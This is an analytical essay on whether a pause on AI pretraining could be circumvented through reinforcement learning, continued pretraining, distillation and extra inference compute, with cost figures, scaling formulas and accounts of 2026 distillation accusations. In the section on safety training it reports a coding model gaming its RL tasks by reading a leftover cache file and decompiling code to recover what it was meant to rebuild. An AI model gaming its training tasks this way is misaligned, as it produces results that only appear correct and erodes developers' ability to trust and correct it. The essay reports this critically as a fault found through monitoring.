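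InstructGPT, which OpenAI fine-tuned on human demonstrations and preferences, had the largest gain in the survey. The gain was above 3,900 at following instructions, but zero on many other language tests. Fine-tuning can therefore produce a very large but narrow gain, whereas a larger pretraining run tends to improve nearly everything. Davidson and colleagues relied on other people's published results, which often gave them only a lower bound. Some of the techniques they surveyed change the prompt or the surrounding software rather than the model's parameters.

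Their survey predates large-scale RL on tasks with checkable answers. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 offer a useful comparison for this kind of RL because they share a pretrained base and differ in their post-training.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces, competitive programming | rating 1134 | rating 2029 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 59.1% | 71.5% |
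| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 24.9% | 30.1% |
| IF-Eval, following format instructions | 86.1% | 83.3% |

R1 improved most in contest mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, and much less elsewhere. It writes out long chains of reasoning before answering, so part of the improvement requires extra computation each time someone uses the model.

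More recent work goes beyond contest problems. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a report by the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that Cursor's Composer 2.5 ranked third on an independent index of coding agents and first on a set of hard software tasks. Cursor built it on a pretrained model that another company had released for free, so a pause on pretraining would not have stopped it. But Cursor evidently doesn't think post-training is enough, because it is also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total computation, and expects a major leap from it.

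### The growing share of training computation

In December 2024, post-training accounted for only 5,000 of the 2.8 million chip-hours DeepSeek used to train V3, or 0.2 percent. A month later, post-training R1 from the V3 base model took 147,000 chip-hours. The first version, R1-Zero, ran for 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, the final R1 ran for about 80 hours on the same cluster, and producing fine-tuning data took the rest. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the total cost was $294,000. Epoch AI puts V3's pretraining at about 2.66 million chip-hours and $5.3 million, so R1's post-training cost around 5.5 percent as much. DeepSeek's figure for R1 leaves out earlier experiments on a smaller model.

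Comparing these numbers with a compute threshold requires converting chip-hours into operations (FLOP). An H800 performs at most 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second, and Epoch AI assumes that RL achieves 5 to 20 percent of that. On that assumption, R1's post-training took between 3 × 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP. V3's pretraining, with 37 billion parameters active for each token, took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula. A cap of 10^24 FLOP per run would have blocked V3, but if DeepSeek already had V3, it could have made R1 with between a fortieth and a tenth of the limit.

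Developers have since used far more computation for RL. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) cites a more than tenfold increase in RL computation from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and a similar leap from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4. Secondary sources report how the computation behind Cursor's models was split between the base model and later training. Digital Applied, a marketing services company, writes on its blog that Composer 1.5 used more computation for post-training than its base model did for pretraining. In a later post, Digital Applied (2026) repeats an estimate by the education company DataCamp that Cursor's own work made up about 85 percent of the computation behind Composer 2.5.

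These estimates are second- and third-hand and concern a company that started from someone else's base model, so they don't establish the share at OpenAI or Anthropic. Still, published estimates range from 0.2 percent to 85 percent over less than two years. Early in this period, Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws based on the scale of pretraining would miss gains made afterwards. As post-training grows, a low enough cap could begin to restrict it, provided that post-training counts toward the cap.

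### How far reinforcement learning scales

If a pause leaves RL unrestricted, its effect depends on how long a fixed model keeps improving. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on this question, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters that practiced mathematics. They found that the share of problems solved follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

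R₀ is the success rate before RL, and R_max is the ceiling that the model approaches as computation C grows. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With invented values of R₀ = 20 percent, R_max = 60 percent, C_mid = 10,000 chip-hours and B = 1, the model solves 40 percent of the problems after 10,000 chip-hours. It solves 50 percent after 30,000 and 56 percent after 90,000, so the first tripling of computation adds 10 percentage points and the second adds 6.

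In their largest experiment, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of training and correctly forecast the results up to 100,000. The ceiling depended on training choices as well as the pretrained model. Higher numerical precision in the model's final layer raised it from 52 to 61 percent in one comparison, and longer rollouts and larger batches also raised it. A developer could apply such changes to an existing model during a pause. The ceiling also applies to only one type of problem, so a developer that stops making gains in mathematics can still train the model on software or biology.

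Later results are less consistent. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) observes that most training budgets end long before the curve flattens, and that up to that point a straight line on a logarithmic scale fits as well. Its forecasts were reliable up to about twice the computation already spent, with more error for coding and planning. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that gains from one of the company's long runs faded after thousands of steps, and that the model sometimes got worse. NVIDIA proposes more rollouts as the remedy. Someone drafting a pause today could not use these curves to calculate how much a frontier model would gain from a year of RL.

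The quality of pretraining limits what RL can achieve. A larger model trained by Khatri and colleagues overtook their 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL computation. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that a model's pretraining loss almost completely predicted its ranking after RL, with correlations between −0.93 and −0.99. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), a simplified mathematical treatment, assigns pretraining the largest share of computation in an ideal allocation, while RL's share first grows and then shrinks as total computation increases. A developer under a pause would therefore get less from RL than one who could also pretrain better models. It would probably still use more computation for RL, since it would have idle chips and few better uses for them.

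### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether RL teaches a model anything new. Most of them test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If RL raises the chance per attempt to 60 percent, the model becomes far more useful, but by this measure it has gained almost no new ability.

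Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this comparison on several families of models with up to 32 billion parameters. The RL-trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models solved more when each had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems within 128 attempts than its RL-trained version did. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's answers to the 25 hardest questions it had solved on another test, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. They concluded that RL makes a model choose good solutions more often from a range that pretraining has fixed, and can even narrow that range. Training on a stronger model's outputs did widen it.

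Two later experiments support them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 problems that a small model solved only after RL and gave the base model 64 attempts at each. The base model solved all 29. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a base model and its RL-trained version side by side on 120 competition problems. The base model wrote the solutions, but the RL-trained model chose the next token wherever the two models' preferred tokens differed. It chose only about 4 percent of the tokens, but this recovered 90.5 percent of the improvement from RL. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35 percent. However, a few choices can redirect a whole solution, and the combined answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's own.

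The opposing evidence comes from longer training and from tasks where the base model almost never succeeds. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and reported strategies that the base model did not find even with extensive sampling. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) points out that those gains were in puzzles built from letters, where the base model was weak. It adds a clearer case, a family of artificial problems that a model never solved in 128 attempts but solved completely after RL in several stages.

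Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, could trace how new strategies formed because they had designed the pretraining data. Their small model learned to rewrite strings of symbols one step at a time. During RL it began to merge several steps into valid shortcuts, and then solved problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. This worked only if pretraining had organized the simple steps in a usable way. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) likewise argues that RL builds new abilities by combining simpler ones.

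These results conflict less than the debate suggests, because RL can strengthen only behavior that turns up in a rollout and scores well. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested this with a game in which the model had to learn when to give up on a key and pick up a hammer. Nine of ten runs with small groups of rollouts learned the switch when 1 in 23 decisions in the pretraining data showed it, but none of 90 runs learned it when 1 in 232 or fewer did. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) similarly attributes the limits of standard RL to the lack of signal from the hardest problems.

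The solutions that appear in a model's rollouts change as training proceeds, however. Suppose a model solves a task once in 10,000 attempts. With 16 rollouts, the chance of at least one success is 0.16 percent. If practice on easier tasks raises the success rate to 1 in 100, that chance rises to 15 percent, and successes appear often enough for RL to learn from them. A developer who orders tasks well can therefore lead a model to solutions that the base model would practically never have produced. Nearly all the published experiments use small models and mathematics or puzzles, so it is still unclear how far this approach can go with a frontier model.

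If RL only makes existing abilities reliable, the models that exist on the day a pause is signed set a limit on capabilities during it. Evaluators could estimate that limit by giving each base model many attempts at dangerous tasks. If RL can keep building new abilities out of old ones, halting pretraining slows progress without setting such a limit.

Even if the skeptical view is right, there is still reason for concern, because long tasks depend on reliability. An agent that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes a 20-step task on about 1 percent of its attempts. At 98 percent per step, it succeeds on 67 percent. Someone who can easily check the results might make do with a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts, but most uses, including harmful ones, require the more reliable model. Whichever theory is right, OpenAI made large gains during its 18 months on a single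 base model, and the dispute is more about when such gains would run out.

### Counting the rollouts

A rule that includes RL under a compute threshold has to state which operations count. A model with N active parameters needs about 2N operations to generate one token and about 6N to train on it. Suppose it generates T tokens of rollouts and the developer trains on one rollout in ten, discarding those that carry no signal or come from tasks the model already masters. Then

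- generation costs 2 × N × T
- training costs 6 × N × (T/10) = 0.6 × N × T
- the total is 2.6 × N × T

Generation makes up 77 percent of the total, so if the rule counts only the parameter updates, the developer reports 0.6NT instead of 2.6NT. A cap of 10^24 FLOP on updates alone would allow the whole run to use 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Share of rollouts used for training | Generation as share of total | Total divided by updates alone |
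|---|---|---|
| All | 25% | 1.3 |
| Half | 40% | 1.7 |
| One in ten | 77% | 4.3 |
| One in fifty | 94% | 17.7 |

The share of rollouts used for training varies. In the experiments DeepSeek describes, the model trains once on every rollout it generates, which puts them in the top row. Khatri and colleagues drop tasks on which all rollouts get the same score, and permanently remove those that the model solves at least 90 percent of the time. A developer who wanted a low official count could generate more rollouts, select more strictly and train on fewer of them.

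Generation should count as training when its purpose is to supply rollouts, because the updates could not happen without it. But it is physically the same as answering customers, with the same model running on the same kind of chip, so a company could record it as inference without an obvious lie. Scoring raises a similar question when another model does the grading, and *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) counts it separately from rollouts and updates. Some methods also run every rollout through an older copy of the model to keep the new one from drifting too far, which takes another 2N operations per token.

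A cap on chip-hours would restrict RL more than a cap on operations. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of their top speed in pretraining but only 5 to 20 percent in RL, because generating text uses them less efficiently. At the midpoints of these ranges, a chip-hour of RL performs half as many operations as a chip-hour of pretraining, so the cap on chip-hours would be about twice as strict on RL.

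### Continued pretraining under another name

A developer can also continue pretraining a finished model, again training it to predict the next token in bulk text or code. The only technical difference from a new pretraining run is that the parameters start out trained instead of random. Since this happens after the original pretraining, a company can truthfully call it post-training. Other common names are continued pretraining and mid-training.

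For Composer 2 and 2.5, Cursor continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on a large amount of code before starting reinforcement learning (RL). Rush writes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that a lower pretraining loss led to better results after RL. Continued pretraining could therefore raise the limit that a pause on new models puts on RL.

Repeated fine-tuning can add a large amount of training even under a per-run cap. For the hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, originally trained on 10 trillion tokens, training on another 1.5 trillion would take 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just below a cap of 10^24 per run. Four such rounds would add 6 trillion tokens without any of them exceeding the cap. A cumulative cap would prevent this, but someone would have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. Existing laws set their own thresholds for this.

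Developers can also combine separate runs into a single model without intending to evade a rule. For its V4 series, DeepSeek trains specialist versions for different subjects, each with fine-tuning and RL, and then distills their skills into one model. An agreement would have to specify whether this counts as one run or several.

The boundary between training stages is disappearing even within a single run. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) mixes mid-training text into the RL updates, so a single parameter update can come from both kinds of training. In its tests of generalization, the combination gave the best results at nearly every budget. Developers have an ordinary technical reason to mix the stages, so an inspector who finds text prediction inside an RL run cannot conclude that anyone is hiding a pretraining run.

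### Safety training uses the same methods

An agreement could avoid many of these problems by banning all post-training, but that would also stop much of the work that makes models safer. Developers teach a model to refuse requests for help with weapons by showing it examples of refusals or scoring its rollouts for harmlessness. They teach it mathematics in the same way, by showing it solutions or scoring its answers. Both kinds of training use the same chips, software and parameter updates, and differ only in the prompts and scoring.

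Safety training and capability training sometimes can't be told apart even by their purpose. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human preferences so that it would do what users asked, which is a central aim of alignment. The same training made the model much more useful, with a compute-equivalent gain of more than 3,900. A model that follows instructions well is easier to control but also more helpful to someone with bad intentions.

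RL also creates faults, and removing them may take more training. While Composer 2.5 was training to rebuild deleted features, it found a leftover cache file and used it to work out a deleted function's signature. In another case, it decompiled Java code to recover the interface it was supposed to rebuild. Cursor discovered these workarounds through monitoring. If a pause on all training had begun then, Cursor could have fixed the tasks but not the behavior the model had already learned. Anthropic wanted its own six-week delay partly for alignment work, which would be difficult without any post-training.

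Exempting safety training has the opposite weakness, because developers rarely do it separately from other training. For R1's general RL, DeepSeek used 66,000 questions to make the model more helpful and 12,000 to make it less harmful, with a separate scoring model for each purpose. An inspector could count the questions in each set, but both sets changed the same parameters.

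## Distillation from a stronger model

A stronger model can supply solutions that a weaker one would never find in its own rollouts. During a pause, a developer behind the frontier could use distillation for as long as it had a stronger model's outputs to train on.

### What the student learns from

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model in training the student. In the classic form, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match the teacher's output probabilities. At each position in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Training reduces the difference between the two models' probabilities, which researchers often measure as

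loss = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x) / q(x))

where p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x, q(x) is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose a sentence begins "The train was late, so she took the". The teacher gives "bus" 70 percent, "taxi" 25 and "tram" 5, while the student gives them 40, 20 and 40. The loss is 0.34, and it falls to zero when the student agrees with the teacher. An ordinary text has only one continuation, so from that the student might learn that "bus" came next, but not that "taxi" was also reasonable.

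Matching the teacher's probabilities requires its weights or an interface that returns the probabilities, and commercial services usually return few or none. The two models also normally have to split text into the same tokens.

Training on the teacher's written answers requires far less access. The developer collects the teacher's answers to a set of questions and fine-tunes the student on them, as it would on answers written by people. According to *Validity-Calibrated Reasoning Distillation* (2026), if the answers include the teacher's step-by-step reasoning, the student can pick up strong reasoning without costly training from scratch. Some companies show customers only a summary of the reasoning, partly to prevent this.

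In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher assigns a probability to each token the student chose. The student therefore gets feedback on every token, whereas RL typically provides one score per rollout.

| Form | What the teacher provides | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | Probabilities for each next token | Weights, or an interface that returns probabilities |
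| On-policy distillation | Probabilities for text the student wrote | The same |
| Training on answers or reasoning | Written text | Ordinary use of the model |
| Distilling one's own model | Any of the above | The developer already has it |

A developer that distills its own model has that model's weights and full reasoning, and it can use a teacher that nobody outside the company has seen.

### A thousand examples or 800,000

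In January 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller open models on the 800,000 examples it had assembled for R1. A few weeks later, Muennighoff and colleagues trained s1, a model with 32 billion parameters, on only 1,000 questions with reasoning from Google's Gemini. The training took about seven H100-hours. The computation figures in the table come from multiplying parameters by tokens by six for DeepSeek's models, and from the chip-hours for s1.

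| Student | Teacher | Examples | Training computation | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | R1 | 800,000 | about 10^20 FLOP | 28.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | R1 | 800,000 | about 4.5 × 10^20 FLOP | 55.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | R1 | 800,000 | about 2 × 10^21 FLOP | 72.6% |
| s1, 32 billion | Gemini | 1,000 | about 10^19 FLOP | 56.7% |

R1 itself scored 79.8 percent. DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with RL alone, and it reached only 47 percent, so distillation worked much better. The model that became s1 had scored 26.7 percent before fine-tuning. Its gain probably came mostly from skills that Qwen had learned in pretraining, because a thousand examples are too few to teach much mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues chose their thousand questions from about 59,000, and part of the final score came from making the model think longer.

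The most compute-intensive student in the table used about 0.2 percent of the compute allowed under a 10^24 FLOP cap. That figure excludes the teacher's compute, which could be either included in a threshold or left out.

On-policy distillation may also take less computation than RL. In 2025 the American company Thinking Machines reported that distillation needed 7 to 10 times fewer training steps than RL and 50 to 100 times less computation. If that is right, a follower could copy the result of a leader's RL run with 1 or 2 percent of the computation. But *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026), which tests this claim, notes that Thinking Machines did not report each method's chip-hours or training time. According to *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), an update with a teacher takes slightly more computation than one in ordinary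 RL, because the teacher is usually the larger model. Any saving therefore has to come from fewer updates or shorter rollouts. In that paper's experiment, with a 4-billion-parameter student and an 8-billion-parameter teacher, a mixture of RL and distillation soon took less time per step than RL because the student picked up the teacher's more concise style.

### Limits of the student and the teacher

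Small students remain far behind their teacher on hard problems. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) tested on-policy distillation on students with as few as 0.6 billion parameters. On simple school mathematics, students of every size came close to the teacher when they had many attempts. On the 2026 AIME competition, the students with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters reached at most a tenth of the teacher's single-attempt score when they reasoned at length. No student's single-attempt score after distillation matched its many-attempt score before distillation. This resembles what skeptics of RL claim, that training mainly makes existing abilities reliable.

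A much stronger teacher can be hard for a small student to follow. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter student got more useful guidance from a copy of itself that had seen a correct solution than from larger models. An 8-billion-parameter teacher worked best for a 1.7-billion-parameter student on one of the tests. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that the benefits of a stronger teacher can outweigh this mismatch, largely because a better teacher produces more usable training data. It recommends first checking that distillation improves on the original model at all.

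That check is worthwhile because a poor teacher may not improve its student at all. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained students with under a billion parameters to write summaries, using two teachers of equal size. One teacher scored 88.6 on a checklist, and its student scored 75.1. The other scored 68.8, and its student scored 56.9, practically the same as the untrained student's score of about 56.4.

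During a pause, these limits favor developers that already have a large pretrained model, because that model can learn a great deal from a better teacher. A developer with only small models would first need a new pretraining run, which the pause forbids. But most of the 2026 experiments use very small students, so they provide little evidence about how close a trillion-parameter model could get to its teacher's performance.

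Students can acquire a teacher's habits along with its skills. *Imprinting* (2026) trained students on correct answers that three versions of a teacher gave to science questions. One version was inclined to accept harmful requests and another to avoid them. Every student saw the same questions, none of which were harmful requests, yet distillation could shift the students' behavior. A developer therefore can't assume that checking the answers for errors and harmful content makes them safe to train on.

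### The accusations of 2026

American companies began publishing figures on unauthorized distillation in February 2026. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks*. OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories, as Computer Weekly reported.

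The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused three Chinese developers of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. According to Anthropic, the developers targeted Claude's abilities in reasoning, programming and the use of software tools. DeepSeek also allegedly used Claude to grade answers, which can supply the scores for reinforcement learning. Anthropic also reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

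Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls against China, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Its post also gives outsiders no data to check the attribution. The numbers don't show how much the accused companies gained. DeepSeek's alleged total is less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples it used for R1, but s1 improved a lot with a thousand examples.

The US government then made similar accusations. In April the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A State Department cable named the same three companies, as TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* reported. In July the Trump administration accused Moonshot of illegally using Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model, Kimi K3. China replied that its AI sector had made its progress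 independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reports that several researchers complained about the lack of evidence.

In September the NSA, CISA and FBI published a longer list of allegations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They also alleged that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

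Part of the advisory is hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and neither American model was out by the middle of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then their dates are wrong.

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press (*China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, ABC News, 2026). The Chinese Foreign Ministry told Washington to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears". China's Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation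 claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). Three weeks later, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

The two governments had discussed the matter privately in July. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, American officials warned Chinese regulators in Chengdu that some of the activity could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side was open to acting in such cases but made no concrete commitments.

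Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October Washington had issued no comprehensive policy on distillation and had not put any of the accused developers on its trade blacklist over it. American companies instead strengthened their technical defenses, apparently with some success. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), also from Reuters, an unnamed source says better safeguards against distillation partly explain the delay to Z.AI's next flagship model.

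### How much of the catch-up is copying

The leading Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so the gap between American and Chinese models is closely related to the gap between closed and open-weight ones. In July 2026, Nathan Lambert estimated in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* that the gap had shrunk from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5.

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Lambert thinks distillation contributed at most a little to Kimi K3. Moonshot reports scaling efficiency about 2.5 times better than its previous generation's, and attributes the improvement to changes in architecture, training and data.

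Kimi K3's uneven results fit the other view better. The model came close to the frontier on popular benchmarks but lagged well behind in mathematics and in a British test of cyber skills. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, both weaknesses could be signs of distillation. They could also mean Moonshot focused its own training on what popular benchmarks measure. Distillation probably saved Chinese developers time without being the main source of their progress, but public evidence is too weak to quantify its contribution.

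### Catching up with a leader that has stopped

The percentage matters a great deal if the leader stops. Suppose a follower stays a constant four months behind a leader, and measure progress in months at the leader's normal pace. Each month, the follower makes a months of progress through its own work. Distillation adds k × G, where G is the gap, because a teacher further ahead has more to teach. The gap is constant if

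a + k × G = 1

If the leader stops completely while the follower carries on, the follower catches up after

t = (1/k) × ln(1 + k × G / a)

months. From then on it has nothing left to copy and moves ahead at rate a.

| Share of the follower's progress that came from distillation | Months to catch up | Position after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.5 | 6.0 months ahead |
| 50% | 5.5 | 3.2 months ahead |
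| 80% | 8.0 | 0.8 months ahead |

These numbers are invented and the model is very simple, but they illustrate why the dispute matters. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". That would be true only if a were zero, but Lambert and the two people who spoke to Reuters say the developers have made considerable progress of their own.

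The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese developers would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms and models to steal. The table supports this argument if distillation accounts for most of China's progress. If it accounts for a fifth, the United States would lose its lead in less than five months by halting unilaterally.

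In a reciprocal pause, the follower also has to stop its large runs, so *a* would fall. If *a* halved, catching up would take about 8 months in the first row and 11 in the last. A one-year pause would still erase the gap, unless the leader used the time for its own research and post-training. The world's best model would not have improved, but more developers would have a model close to it.

The leader could withdraw its models from sale or restrict who can use them, though this would hurt its business considerably. Even then, rivals would keep the answers they had already collected. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because the answer to one expensive query can be used repeatedly. For example, Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples for training a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters.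 A follower that expects a pause therefore has good reason to collect answers before the pause begins.

### Cheap copies of an unreleased model

The leader can also benefit by distilling its own models, as Anthropic says frontier laboratories routinely do. A company that finished a very large model just before a pause could keep it private and use the pause to transfer its abilities to smaller models.

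If the large model uses a trillion parameters for each token and the small one uses 100 billion, the same chips can generate about ten times as much text with the small one. The company could sell a model it previously couldn't afford to offer, or run ten times as many automated researchers. Its best model would be no more capable, but customers could see a new and better product during the pause. A rival would struggle to tell whether the improvement came from distilling an old model or from a secret training run.

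Distillation therefore brings the follower closer to abilities that already exist elsewhere, while it makes the leader's own abilities cheaper to use. The follower depends on the leader's outputs, but the leader can distill its own models without anyone's permission. The AI Futures Project has a related worry about companies under a domestic slowdown. It suggests that they agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on data from their customers' use, and warns that they might generate training data in advance.

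### Lawful diffusion or an unfair gain

Distillation is not illegal in itself, and knowledge has always spread from leaders to followers. American companies learn from Chinese models too. According to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, Thinking Machines fine-tuned its Inkling model partly on outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Beijing has in turn accused American firms of training models on Chinese examples, as Deccan Chronicle reported in July (*Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, 2026). On this view, a follower that catches up during a pause has done nothing wrong, since it promised to stop large training runs but never promised to remain behind. Lambert also argues that strong open models make power in AI less concentrated.

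The leader has reason to see it differently. It paid for the research, and OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models. Dmitri Alperovitch, chairman of a policy research group, calls the practice theft in a Just Security article and urges the US government to respond with escalating legal measures. During a pause, the leader would also give up time it could have used to extend its lead, while the follower used that time to catch up at a fraction of the original cost. A company that shares Amodei's fear of authoritarian states may refuse a pause in which it would lose its lead.

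Breach of contract explains only part of this grievance. A follower could lawfully close the gap by distilling an open-weight model with its maker's permission, just as it could by doing its own research, and the leader would still lose its advantage. Breaking another company's terms of use also does not by itself break a limit on training runs. If the leader wants a pause to preserve its lead, it has to negotiate for that openly, and the follower will probably ask for something in return, such as a limit on distilling unreleased models.

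Safety is a better reason than fairness for both sides to care about catch-up. Anthropic warns that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. If the teacher can help someone make a biological weapon, each student that acquires this ability without the refusals adds to the danger, even though the frontier has not moved. If a developer then publishes the student's weights, the two sides cannot recall the copies through a later agreement.

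## Spending more computation when a model is used

A developer that stops every kind of training can still get better answers from its existing models by running them longer or running more copies. It could use the chips the pause leaves idle. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The difference presumably comes from more efficient ways of running models.

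### Four ways to use more computation

The simplest method is to let the model reason for longer. It can use the extra tokens to break a problem into steps, notice mistakes and try another approach. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion parameters uses 2 × 10^14 FLOP for a 1,000-token answer and a hundred times as much for a 100,000-token answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) discusses a chart that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. Using roughly a hundred times as much computation for inference raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20 to 80 percent, while using a hundred times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from 33 to 66 percent. These figures are rough because OpenAI left the numbers off the chart's computation axis.

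A developer can also have the model attempt the same problem many times and select one answer. The developer can do this by running automated tests on each attempt, having another model judge the attempts, or taking the most common answer.

A search guided by a checker selects among attempts before they are complete. The model might write four possible first steps and then four continuations of each. The checker, a scoring model, ranks the 16 partial solutions and keeps the best four, and the process repeats. This saves the computation needed to finish hopeless attempts, but a poor checker will throw away good ones.

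Agents can also divide a problem among themselves. Each works on one part, using tools such as a programming environment, and sends its results to the others. This suits tasks too long for a single attempt.

*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared several selection and search methods under identical conditions. No method was best in every case, but for each type of model, the best achievable result improved as the compute budget grew.

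### The chance of at least one success

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

When p is 5 percent, ten attempts give a 40 percent chance of at least one success, and 60 attempts give a 95 percent chance. For small p, it takes about 3/p attempts to reach 95 percent, so a harder problem with a p one-tenth as large needs ten times as many attempts.

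The formula overestimates success when p is an average over many problems. Suppose a test has two problems, and the model solves one of them half the time and the other never. The average is 25 percent, so the formula predicts 94 percent success after ten attempts. But the model will almost certainly solve the first problem and still fail the second, for a score of 50 percent. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that using the average can never underestimate the result.

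The error is large in practice. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined a small Llama model from Meta that solved mathematics problems 27 percent of the time on average. The formula predicts 96 percent success within ten attempts, but a calculation from the model's success rate on each problem gave 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a different model may not help much, since Google's Gemma tended to fail on the same problems. The two models' success rates had a correlation of 0.80.

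### Recognizing the right answer

A correct attempt is useful only if someone can pick it out. With enough attempts, the Llama model produced at least one correct answer to 98 percent of the problems, but its most common answer was correct for only about 43 percent. If a model makes the same mistake more often than it finds the solution, more attempts make that mistake more likely to be chosen as the most common answer.

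Iyengar gives a formula for a system that picks at random among the attempts a checker accepts. Let a be the probability that an attempt is correct and accepted, and b the probability that it is wrong and accepted. Then

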